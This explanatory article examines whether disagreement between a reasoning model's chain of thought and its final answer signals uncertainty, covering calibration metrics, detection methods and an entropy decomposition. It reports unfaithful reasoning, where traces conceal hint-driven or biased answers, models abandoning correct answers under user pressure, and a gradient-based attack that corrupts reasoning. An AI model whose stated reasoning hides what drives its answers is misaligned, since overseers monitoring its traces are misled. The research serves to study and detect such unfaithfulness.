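# Mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer as a signal of uncertainty

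## Reasoning traces, answers and calibration

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Graders mark only the final answer. The trace conclusion is the answer a careful reader would give after seeing only the trace. It usually agrees with the final answer, and a case where the two differ is a mismatch. For example, the trace for a multiple-choice question might give a reason against A, C and D and find that B meets every condition, which makes B the trace conclusion, but the model then writes "Answer: C".

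Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Chinese legal exam questions by rewarding correct answers, and they print one of its outputs in *CLARity*. In the question, one company borrows equipment from another, damages it, agrees to buy it, and loses it in a fire before paying. The reasoning trace accepts options A (the buyer bears the risk) and D (a clause on keeping ownership must be in writing). It rejects option C (the buyer still owes the price) on the ground that the equipment no longer has any value. Yet the trace's last line and the final answer both give A and C, which matches the answer key, so the model got full marks.

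A mismatch between a language model's reasoning and its answer may show that the model was unsure, just as a person who argues for one thing and then says another may be undecided. If so, a tool could flag mismatched answers for checking. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in *Beg to Differ*. They removed the final answers from some 65,000 traces from six models and had a judge model, a second language model, infer each answer from the remaining text. For Llama-4-Scout in English, the trace failed to support 1.4% of correct final answers and 10.9% of incorrect ones. They suggest that the models' inconsistency on wrong answers "may reflect their own uncertainty".

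They did not test that suggestion, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The judge model's choice matched the human annotators' agreed choice on only 62.5% of a 24-trace sample. More importantly, a model can be wrong without being unsure, so linking mismatch to error does not establish that it is linked to uncertainty. Outcome-only reinforcement learning could also explain the mismatch, because it rewards a correct final answer and ignores the content of the trace. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied image-and-text models trained this way and found that when the trace and the final answer disagree, the answer is right more often than the trace's conclusion. A mismatch may therefore reflect an error in the trace rather than uncertainty about the answer.

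### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

This $p_k$ is the token probability. The software running the model picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Many models write a marker to close the trace and another to open the answer, but trace and answer form a single string of tokens, and the same process produces both. With $x$ for the question, $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer:

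$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

Each factor is a product of token probabilities. The second factor is the important one here because the model computes its answer probabilities with the whole trace in its context, including any conclusion it has already written. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025), by Huang, Huang and colleagues, shows how strongly that conclusion can influence the answer. They kept a model's trace fixed, shuffled the answer options, and had the model answer again. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on worked examples gave the same answer both times on only 5.9% of questions from TempCompass, a set of questions about videos. They attribute this to traces often ending with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", which ties the answer to a letter even after that letter is assigned to a different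 option.

Still, the trace does not fix the answer. Suppose that after a trace in favor of B, the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.90 and "C" a probability of 0.08. Random sampling will then produce "Answer: C" about once in twelve runs, so the mismatch occurs by chance. If "C" instead has a probability of 0.97, the mismatch will occur nearly every time the model answers from that trace, and there is almost no uncertainty in the answer given the trace. A reader who sees only the trace and the answer cannot tell these cases apart. The answer may also be nearly certain given one trace but very uncertain before the trace is generated, because another trace would have led to a different answer. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates uncertainty given the question alone from uncertainty given the question and a particular trace.

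### Calibration and discrimination

Testing whether mismatch is a useful warning requires a way to grade warnings. Researchers usually grade confidence scores, which are numbers between 0 and 1 attached to answers. A score can come from token probabilities, from a number the model states when asked (verbalized confidence), or from sampling agreement, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. Verbalized confidence needs checking before anyone relies on it, because Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that the reasoning models of early 2025 were typically overconfident. A mismatch detector could also supply a crude score, with low confidence for a mismatch and high confidence otherwise.

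A good confidence score has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the confidence matches how often the predictions are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Discrimination means that correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones.

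The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950, needs no bins. With $\hat p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, it is the mean squared error:

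$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is again better. The Brier score mixes the two virtues, so a drop in it does not by itself show better calibration, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

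The measures can disagree badly. Here are ten answers, five of them correct:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, so AUROC is 1. Now sort the answers into bins of width 0.1. The top bin has accuracy 1 and average confidence 0.97, a gap of 0.03. The next bin down has accuracy 0 and average confidence 0.87, a gap of 0.87. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.45, which is terrible. The Brier score is 0.38. (With bins of width 0.2, all ten answers would share one bin and ECE would come out at 0.42. This sensitivity to the choice of bins is a known weakness of the measure.)

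A score that gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, both better than before, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any constant score that equals a model's overall accuracy.

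Researchers disagree about whether it matters more for a confidence score to be calibrated or to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking less useful in deployment, where people need numbers they can take literally. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, which measures ranking, because stated confidences are often off in scale and sampling agreement changes in coarse steps that depend on the number of runs. Ranking seems the right place to start for mismatch, which has no natural scale. With some graded answers, one can fit a curve that maps raw mismatch scores to observed accuracy, but this won't help if the scores don't rank the answers well in the first place.

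The presence of a mismatch alone does poorly at separating correct from incorrect answers. After ordinary outcome-only training, Lin and colleagues found that trace and answer were consistent on 951 of 1,236 correctly answered questions and 513 of 878 incorrectly answered ones. Using mismatch as a binary score on these data gives an AUROC of about 0.59. The English figures for Llama-4-Scout from Ovalle and colleagues give about 0.55. Mismatches are more common among wrong answers, but most wrong answers come with a trace that supports them, so a mismatch detector misses those errors.

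The practical use of a confidence score is selective answering, in which a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. Terven and colleagues attach payoffs to this. A correct answer earns $1-\tau$, an incorrect one loses $\tau$, and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau,$$

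so it pays to answer exactly when $p$ is above $\tau$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing an equivalent rule into test instructions, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake, where $t$ is the threshold. Two figures describe the result: coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

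Calibration matters here even though the ranking is good. With $\tau$ set at 0.8, all ten answers in the table clear the threshold, so the system answers everything and scores 5 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8 = −3, whereas abstaining on all ten would score 0. If the confidences are rescaled so that the bottom five fall below 0.8, coverage drops to 50%, selective risk drops to zero, and the total score rises to +1.

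The gains can be substantial on real questions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B and compared it with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On the trivia set TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. But with the same TriviaQA calibration, it did worse on a second question set, NQ-Open, than a system that never answers. A score that works on one kind of question may not work on another, and this includes scores built on mismatch.

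### Mismatch and unfaithful reasoning

Reasoning is unfaithful when the trace misrepresents what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) lists steps that contradict the final answer among the behavioral signs of unfaithfulness. Such a mismatch is a fair sign, but mismatch and unfaithfulness can each occur without the other.

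A reasoning trace can be faithful even when it doesn't match the final answer. Suppose a question asks for 0.35 meters in centimeters, where option B is 35 cm and option C is 3.5 cm. The trace multiplies by 100 and gets 35, but the final answer is C. If the model did work from that calculation and misplaced the decimal point when matching the result to an option, the trace accurately records the work, and the error came afterward. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...* (2025) describes valid calculations that end in the wrong option because of a faulty decimal or unit conversion, and reports incorrect option selection in about 9% of a Llama model's multiple-choice outputs.

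Arcuschin and colleagues report the opposite case. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered No in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning in the printed trace that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. They then asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. By the same reasoning the answer is Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs, reasoning in the printed trace that "south of" means little between places on different continents. Each printed trace supports its own answer, so neither contains a mismatch. Together they suggest that something unstated, perhaps a leaning toward No on questions of this form, influenced the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the change of wording might instead have altered which facts the model recalled,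 though they also found signs of such biases in models' internal activations before the reasoning began.

This quiet kind of unfaithfulness may well be the most common. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that the typical failure is reasoning that continues after the answer has in effect settled, rather than open contradiction. (The paper calls such steps "mismatch" events, but it means a gap between the text and the model's internal state, not between the trace and the answer.) A tool that checks only for contradictions between trace and answer would miss most of these failures.

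In 2022 Wei and colleagues popularized chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's accuracy on hard problems by getting it to write intermediate steps. Self-consistency, which followed the same year, samples several traces for one question and keeps the most common final answer. The first faithfulness tests came in 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, such as hints toward a particular answer, and found that models often followed them without mentioning them in the trace. Lanham and colleagues altered the traces themselves, for instance by inserting mistakes, to see whether the answers changed. The models in these studies are long out of date, and the numbers are of historical interest only. The methods are still in use, but they were built to find out what drives an answer rather than how sure the model is of it.

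## Kinds of mismatch and how they are detected

Published mismatch rates range from under 1% to more than 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in what studies count as a mismatch and how they count it, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it.

### What studies count

The clearest kind of mismatch is a final answer that contradicts a conclusion stated explicitly in the trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The question was where tonsil tissue is commonly found, and the correct option was C. After the model answered, the user asked only "Are you sure?" In the new trace, the model went through the options again and ended with "The answer is C", but its final answer was D.

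They put this kind of pressure on the model for eight rounds per question by expressing doubt, appealing to experts and suggesting wrong answers. When Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still reached the right option in 50.7% of cases on a set of general-knowledge questions and in 50.0% on a harder set, MMLU-Pro. With the model's thinking mode off, these shares fell to 12.8% and 14.6%. The samples are small (67 and 40 switches with thinking on), and the figures cover only answers that the model changed under pressure, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

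In a looser kind of mismatch, the trace doesn't support the final answer but doesn't clearly support another one either. Ovalle and colleagues count a trace as unsupportive if it points to a different option or is inconclusive. In one of their examples, Llama-3.3-70B estimates the share of the world's population living in poorer countries. The trace hovers between 40% and 55% and ends with a remark that more data are necessary, so it doesn't support whichever option the model then picks. Such cases look more promising as signs of uncertainty than open contradictions do, because the hesitation appears in the text.

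*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a rubric for auditing traces, has separate terms for such cases: "reasoning reversal" when the trace's conclusion and the answer point in different directions, "reasoning abandonment" when the answer ignores considerations the trace raised, and "perfunctory reasoning" when the trace is too thin to have produced the answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) count a silent correction as a mismatch, but they treat the output as consistent if the text after the trace identifies what was wrong in the trace and explains the change.

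Many reasoning models also write a short explanation between the trace and the answer. New reasoning in that explanation can lead to an answer that differs from the trace's conclusion, and some studies measure this new reasoning directly. Others compare what the trace and the answer text disclose. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looks at answers influenced by a hint in the prompt and counts the cases where the trace mentions the hint but the answer text does not. The rate ranges from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The trace and the answer can still agree on which option is right in these cases, so they are not mismatches in the sense used here.

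### Reasoning that changes while the answer stays

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, measure something different again: whether a small change to a question can spoil the reasoning and leave the answer intact. Their method, MATCHA, has the model answer first and write its reasoning afterward. It inserts random tokens into the question, about one for every five already there. It then uses gradients, which estimate how much each token affects the output, to replace the inserted tokens with more disruptive ones. The search maximizes

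$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{opt}} = \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how far the reasoning has moved from the original, $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures how far the answer has moved, and $\lambda$ balances the two. One judge model blocks replacements that change the meaning of the question, and another, GPT-3.5-turbo, decides whether the new reasoning is wrong.

In one example, a garbled question about balloons led a small DeepSeek-R1 model to give the correct answer, 16, and then count two balloons twice and reach 18. Across three question sets, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters kept the right answer but gave wrong reasoning on 3.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 13.7% (Llama-3-8B) of the questions they had originally answered correctly. A second version of the attack changes the question's numerical representation instead of its words. With this version, the rate was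 33.1% for the DeepSeek-R1 model on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions.

The careful search adds less than one might expect. On grade-school math problems with Llama-3-8B, the full method succeeded 14.7% of the time and random insertions alone succeeded 10.0% of the time. A bigger limitation is that the model writes its answer before its reasoning. The reasoning therefore cannot have produced the answer, so MATCHA tests how stable the model's after-the-fact justification is. A model that reasons first might behave quite differently.

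### Text matching

The detector that takes the least compute is a program that searches the trace for an explicit answer, extracts the final answer by similar rules, and compares the two. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) used such a program on ten open-weight models that take images as well as text. They planted one false sentence about the image, such as one giving the wrong wall color, at the start of each trace, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with a true one. That left 24,451 traces.

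The program found an explicit answer in only 34.0% of the traces. It misses traces that argue clearly for an option without naming it in the expected form, so the counts are lower bounds. In 2,914 traces the stated answer was the false one, and 742 of these had a correct final answer. Only 22 traces stated the correct answer but had the false one as the final answer. Together these mismatches make up about 3% of all the traces.

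The program can also report false mismatches. When Lyu and colleagues ran it on the final answers, it disagreed with their more careful official reading 9.3% of the time, three times the mismatch rate. But an extraction error creates a false mismatch only when it produces a different answer rather than a blank. Google's Gemini model separately read a sample and found that 22.7% of the false conclusions were overturned, close to the program's 25.5%, so the count is probably about right.

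Formatting can cause errors in mismatch detection even when the extraction rules work as intended. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 models sometimes answered multiple-choice questions with a computed value instead of an option letter. If the trace ends with "B" and the final answer is "35 cm", a simple matcher will flag a mismatch even when option B is 35 cm. Traces that hit a length limit can also mislead, because the last option mentioned before the cut may be one that the model was about to reject. Han and colleagues discard cut-off outputs for this sort of reason. They also found that Qwen3-8B often left its trace empty when judging whether a research paper should be accepted. An empty trace has no conclusion to compare with the answer, and they dropped that result from their analysis.

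### Judge models

A judge model can recognize a conclusion that the trace expresses in unexpected words. It receives the trace, and sometimes the question, and returns either an option or a verdict that there is no clear conclusion. The judge in the tonsil study was Qwen3-32B itself. It saw up to 6,000 characters of the trace and the list of valid letters, but neither the question nor the correct answer. To check its verdicts, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same text for 100 traces that Qwen3-32B had judged to support the correct option, but whose final answer was wrong. GPT-4o chose the same letter for 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and chose a different letter for one. It never failed to find a clear conclusion in traces whose correct conclusion matched the final answer, which suggests that some of the mismatched traces were less conclusive.

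Han and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to identify the position taken in each part of an output and compared its labels with those of human annotators on 1,035 decisions. Its micro-F1 score was 0.952, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is far better than the 62.5% agreement that Ovalle and colleagues reported, probably because finding a conclusion stated in the trace is easier than inferring one from the steps alone, as Ovalle and colleagues required. Even their two human annotators agreed only 80% of the time on that task.

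In one of their printed examples, the judge model misidentified the answer that the reasoning trace supported. The question is about population growth, and the trace rejects option A and argues for option D. The judge returned A, even though its explanation paraphrases the trace's argument for D. If the evaluated model's final answer was D, the judge's error made a consistent output look like a mismatch.

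Judges are also less reliable when the labels are finer. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, Claude and Gemini each sorted 3,000 traces by how they handled the planted sentence, and they agreed on 89.5% of the labels. Their agreement on whether a trace noted the conflict with the image was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Outside readers

An outside reader is a second model that is given the question and the first model's reasoning trace, then produces its own answer. If the two answers differ, the trace may not support the first model's answer. But the second model may be able to answer correctly without the trace, so its answer may not depend on what the trace contains.

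Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, show how large this problem can be, although their aim was to save computing costs. They stopped seven reasoning models after a fixed number of tokens on five multiple-choice question sets and made them answer immediately. They compared these forced answers with the choices of an outside reader called Jev, which scores the options without writing any text. Jev received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the trace. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, overall accuracy was 75.8% with Jev's choices and 71.7% with forced answers. The amount of text each model received might partly explain the gap, so they repeated the comparison on the interrupted questions, giving both the same 1,000 tokens. Jev was still more accurate, at 65.0% against 57.0%.

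Jev got 68.0% right from the questions alone, more than the reasoners got when forced to answer after 500 tokens of work (65.5%), so its results don't show that the traces supported better answers than the reasoners gave. Two other readers, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, got only about 55% without a trace, so the amount of outside knowledge depends heavily on the reader.

A reader that already knows the right answer can exaggerate the link between mismatch and error. Suppose a trace is vague and the reader knows that the right option is B. If the model answered B, the reader will tend to find support for B in the trace and miss a real mismatch. If the model answered C, the reader will still tend toward B and report a mismatch, even if the trace favored C. The judge that Ovalle and colleagues used saw the question and options along with the trace, so this bias may account for some of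 the difference they found between right and wrong answers. Withholding the question, as in the tonsil study, removes most of the opportunity for this bias. Testing the reader on the question without the trace at least shows how much it already knew.

### The model's own probability

The last method needs no second model. It computes the probability $p(a \mid x, r)$ that the model itself gives to the final answer $a$ after the question $x$ and the trace $r$. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026) use this probability as a consistency check in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*. Their procedure samples responses one at a time and stops only when the candidates pass several tests, one of which is that the best candidate's answer has a high enough probability given its own trace.

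The check can catch a mismatch that came from an unlikely draw, but it misses one that the model would repeat nearly every time from the same trace. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

The tonsil study gives some idea of how often the check would work. It measured Qwen3-32B's probabilities for the option letters just after the trace. Where the trace was right and the final answer wrong, the correct letter was still the most probable one in 83.8% of cases, with an average probability of 0.82. In those cases the model's answer was not its most probable option, so a probability check had a fair chance of catching the mismatch. In the rest, the wrong answer may have looked normal.

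They suggest that the user's wrong suggestion influenced the model as it wrote out its answer, since the mismatches were concentrated in rounds with such suggestions. Chance may also have contributed. Even when the trace and answer were both correct, the right letter had an average probability of 0.96, so random sampling over thousands of answers would produce some mismatches, and the study selects those cases.

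### Planting a false conclusion

All of these methods observe mismatches after the fact. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke them. They added a wrong conclusion to the end of finished reasoning traces ("thinking drafts") and checked whether the answer followed it. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 88 questions on global facts from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. For the main results, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the drafts, and six other open-weight models answered from them.

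The first of two edits, the direct edit, added only a statement that a wrong option is the most appropriate answer. The second, the plausible edit, added a short argument, written by GPT-4o-mini, that continued from the draft and led to the wrong option. The models then answered under both standard answering, where they could write an explanation first, and immediate answering, where they had to give the answer at once.

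This gives two measures. Draft reliance is the share of cases in which standard and immediate answering give the same answer, whatever it is. A low figure means that the explanation after the draft often changes the answer. Draft-answer consistency is the share of cases in which the answer matches the planted conclusion. The table gives both in percent. The arrows run from standard to immediate answering, and the averages cover both edits and both ways of answering.

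| Model | Reliance, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU | Consistency, GPQA, direct edit | Consistency, GPQA, plausible edit | Average consistency, GPQA | Average consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 48.7 | 80.3 | 23.1 → 76.8 | 19.7 → 39.1 | 39.7 | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 68.2 | 78.4 | 41.5 → 71.9 | 27.2 → 33.5 | 43.5 | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 71.2 | 93.1 | 24.3 → 46.7 | 54.3 → 60.2 | 46.4 | 64.6 |
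| R1-Distill 32B | 67.1 | 94.5 | 17.4 → 40.5 | 42.8 → 62.6 | 40.8 | 81.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 | 85.6 | 17.3 → 11.7 | 21.5 → 27.7 | 19.5 | 13.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 66.8 | 78.1 | 14.5 → 23.6 | 28.1 → 53.6 | 29.9 | 49.6 |

On GPQA, the explanation changed the answer in roughly 30% of cases for most models, so it often does more than summarize the draft. Immediate answering raised consistency with the planted conclusion in eleven of the twelve GPQA comparisons, sometimes by a lot. Xiong and colleagues describe the increase as general, but in their MMLU results consistency fell in six of twelve comparisons. The distilled models wrote much shorter explanations on MMLU, averaging 14 tokens for the 14B model, so for some of them immediate answering removed little text.

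QwQ and Skywork-OR1, the two models trained directly by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, followed the planted conclusion least often. QwQ did so in 19.54% of cases on GPQA and 13.39% on MMLU. Skywork-OR1 is the 32B distilled model with further reinforcement learning, so those two make a cleaner comparison. Skywork-OR1's rate was lower than the distilled model's by about 11 percentage points on GPQA and about 32 on MMLU.

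These low rates are not in themselves a fault. A draft may spend hundreds of words establishing that B is correct before the planted sentence gives C as the answer without a reason. A model that answers B has followed everything except that last sentence. A careful reader might well do the same, in which case the trace conclusion is B and there is no mismatch. QwQ's results fit this reading. Its reliance is high and its consistency is low, so it usually reached the same answer with or without an explanation, and that answer was usually not the planted one. The larger distilled models also followed the plausible edit more often than the direct one, as expected if they were responding to reasons.

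Xiong and colleagues accept that a departure from the draft is not always a failure and may improve accuracy when a draft ends badly after sound work. They are concerned about oversight, because someone who monitors a model by reading its drafts needs the answers to follow from them. Lyu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a mismatch can be a correction. They counted 742 returns to the right answer and 22 departures from it. When a final answer overturned the trace in their study, the text after the trace typically started the task again from the image. The imbalance is partly due to the study's design, because they planted only false statements and used only questions that the models could already answer. The counts show that many provoked mismatches are corrections, but they cannot give the proportion in ordinary use.

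### Rates in ordinary output

Few studies report mismatch rates for models that have not been pressured, edited or specially trained. The most detailed figures come from Ovalle and colleagues, who tested six open-weight models available in 2025 on factual multiple-choice questions. In English, the trace failed to support the final answer in 0.91% to 3.11% of cases. Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate, 0.91%, with its thinking mode on, and a rate of 2.16% with it off. Among wrong answers alone, the English rates ranged from 3.4% to 12.9%.

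The rates were higher in most other languages and highest in Korean, at 8.5% to 13.3%, but a problem with the Korean translations could explain much of that increase. Even when the answer was right, Korean traces failed the test 6% to 9% of the time, while no other language exceeded 3% for any model. The judge read machine translations into English, and the researchers manually checked translation quality on 30 Spanish examples.

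Han and colleagues also looked at unedited outputs from twelve open-weight models on tasks ranging from code to legal decisions. They call inconsistency comparatively rare in these outputs. After they inserted flawed reasoning into the traces, about half of the cases failed their faithfulness test, mainly because of inconsistency. Natural mismatches in English thus seem to affect at most a few percent of answers, which is within the error range of some detectors.

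## When a mismatch would express uncertainty

A model can be unsure of an answer because it could write different reasoning traces that lead to different answers, or because the trace it wrote doesn't determine the answer. In the first case, each answer can match its own trace even though the answers differ. A mismatch can arise by chance only if the model is still uncertain after writing the trace.

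### Splitting the uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a question $x$, the answer entropy in bits is

$$H(A \mid x) = -\sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\log_2 p(a \mid x).$$

It is 0 when one answer has all the probability, 1 when two answers are equally likely, and 2 when four are. Here $p(a \mid x)$ is the chance that a fresh run ends in answer $a$, averaged over every trace $r$ the model might write:

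$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r).$$

With $R$ for the randomly drawn trace, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(A \mid x) = I(A; R \mid x) + H(A \mid x, R).$$

The last term, the within-trace uncertainty, is the entropy of the answer after a given trace, averaged over all possible traces and weighted by their probabilities. The mutual information $I(A; R \mid x)$ is the between-trace uncertainty, the average amount by which learning the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. It ranges from zero, when every trace leaves the same answer probabilities, to the answer's total entropy, when every trace determines the answer.

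The split is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any model, but the sizes of the two parts have to be measured. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses the same difference to estimate how much a trace helps a model toward the correct answer. Exact values can't be obtained for language models, so the paper uses the average entropy of the answer's tokens instead. *ODAR* (2026) splits the variance of a model's output in a similar way and assumes that, on rigorous reasoning tasks, more of the variance comes from differences between reasoning paths than from differences within one path. If that is right, mismatches can reflect only the smaller part of a model's uncertainty. But the within-path part in *ODAR* covers only choices of wording after sound reasoning, not traces that never reach a clear conclusion.

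### What one mismatch can reveal

Suppose the trace $r$ concludes $a$. If the model samples its answer at temperature 1, which means drawing directly from its own probabilities, the chance of a mismatch is

$$P(\text{mismatch} \mid x, r) = 1 - p(a \mid x, r).$$

Checking one answer for a mismatch therefore gives only a single noisy sample of the within-trace uncertainty. If the model would give a trace's conclusion as its answer 70% of the time, 30% of sampled answers will be mismatches. The other 70% will match the trace, although the model was just as unsure.

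If chance were the only cause of mismatches, a mismatch would be strong evidence that the trace left the answer uncertain, but a match would be almost no evidence that it did not. For example, if half of all traces left a 30% chance of a mismatch and the other half left a 1% chance, the odds after a mismatch would be 30 to 1 that the trace was one of the uncertain ones. After a match, they would be about 0.7 to 1, which is close to even.

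When a mismatch is nearly certain, there is almost no uncertainty about the answer. With two possible answers, entropy rises with the chance of a mismatch up to 50%, then falls to 0.19 bits at 97%.

### Questions with the same entropy

Consider two questions, each with possible answers A and B. On question 1, every trace concludes A but leaves a 70/30 split between A and B. On question 2, 70% of traces settle firmly on A and 30% settle firmly on B. Over many runs, both questions produce A 70% of the time, so both have the same answer entropy:

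$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

On question 1, all of the uncertainty is within-trace, and 30% of runs contain a mismatch. On question 2, all of it is between-trace, and no run contains one. Sampling agreement counts only the final answers, so it cannot distinguish the two questions. A mismatch detector can distinguish them, but it would treat question 2 as though the model were certain.

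Real questions probably fall in between. On question 3 in the table, 75% of traces conclude A and 25% conclude B, and each trace gives its conclusion a probability of 90%. The total probability of A is again 70%.

| Question | Between-trace entropy (bits) | Within-trace entropy (bits) | Mismatches at temperature 1 | Mismatches at Qwen3's settings | Mismatches with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
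| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns show how much the sampling rule matters. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a mismatch appears only if the most probable answer differs from the trace's conclusion, and the 30% doubt on question 1 never appears in the output.

Most reasoning models run between greedy decoding and temperature 1. The software divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, and a value below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives the settings recommended for Qwen3's thinking mode: a temperature of 0.6, then a limit to the 20 most probable tokens, then a limit to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. With two possible answers, these settings remove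 the less likely one if its original probability was below about 15%. That is why question 3 goes from 10% mismatches to none. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different mismatch rates just because they used different sampling settings.

Users cannot always choose the sampling rule. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's reasoning service accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. Two identical requests to its R1 model at temperature zero gave the same answer with different derivations. Microsoft's documentation lists both temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models on Azure. On such services, users can neither set the temperature to 1 nor look up the probability of a mismatch.

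### Drawing the answer again from the same trace

When the trace is available and the model can continue from it, there is a direct test for chance. The experimenter keeps the question and the trace fixed and has the model answer many times. If the first mismatch was an unlikely draw, most of the new answers will agree with the trace. Several other causes predict something different:

| Cause of the mismatch | New answers from the same trace | Further check |
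|---|---|---|
| Within-trace uncertainty | They split between the trace conclusion and other answers | Token probabilities show the same split |
| Training that has separated the answer from the trace | The mismatched answer returns nearly every time | A trace for a different option barely changes the answer |
| A memorized answer | The mismatched answer returns nearly every time | The model gives it without any trace, and often after a change to the question makes it wrong |
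| An undisclosed hint in the prompt | The mismatched answer returns nearly every time | Without the hint, the same trace leads to its own conclusion |
| New work after the trace | The answers vary only if the new work does | The mismatch disappears when the model must answer at once |
| An extraction error | The recorded mismatch returns whenever the same format does | The full output shows that trace and answer agree |

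An experimenter can therefore use repeated answers to rule out chance, but has to change the trace or the prompt to distinguish between training, memory and hints.

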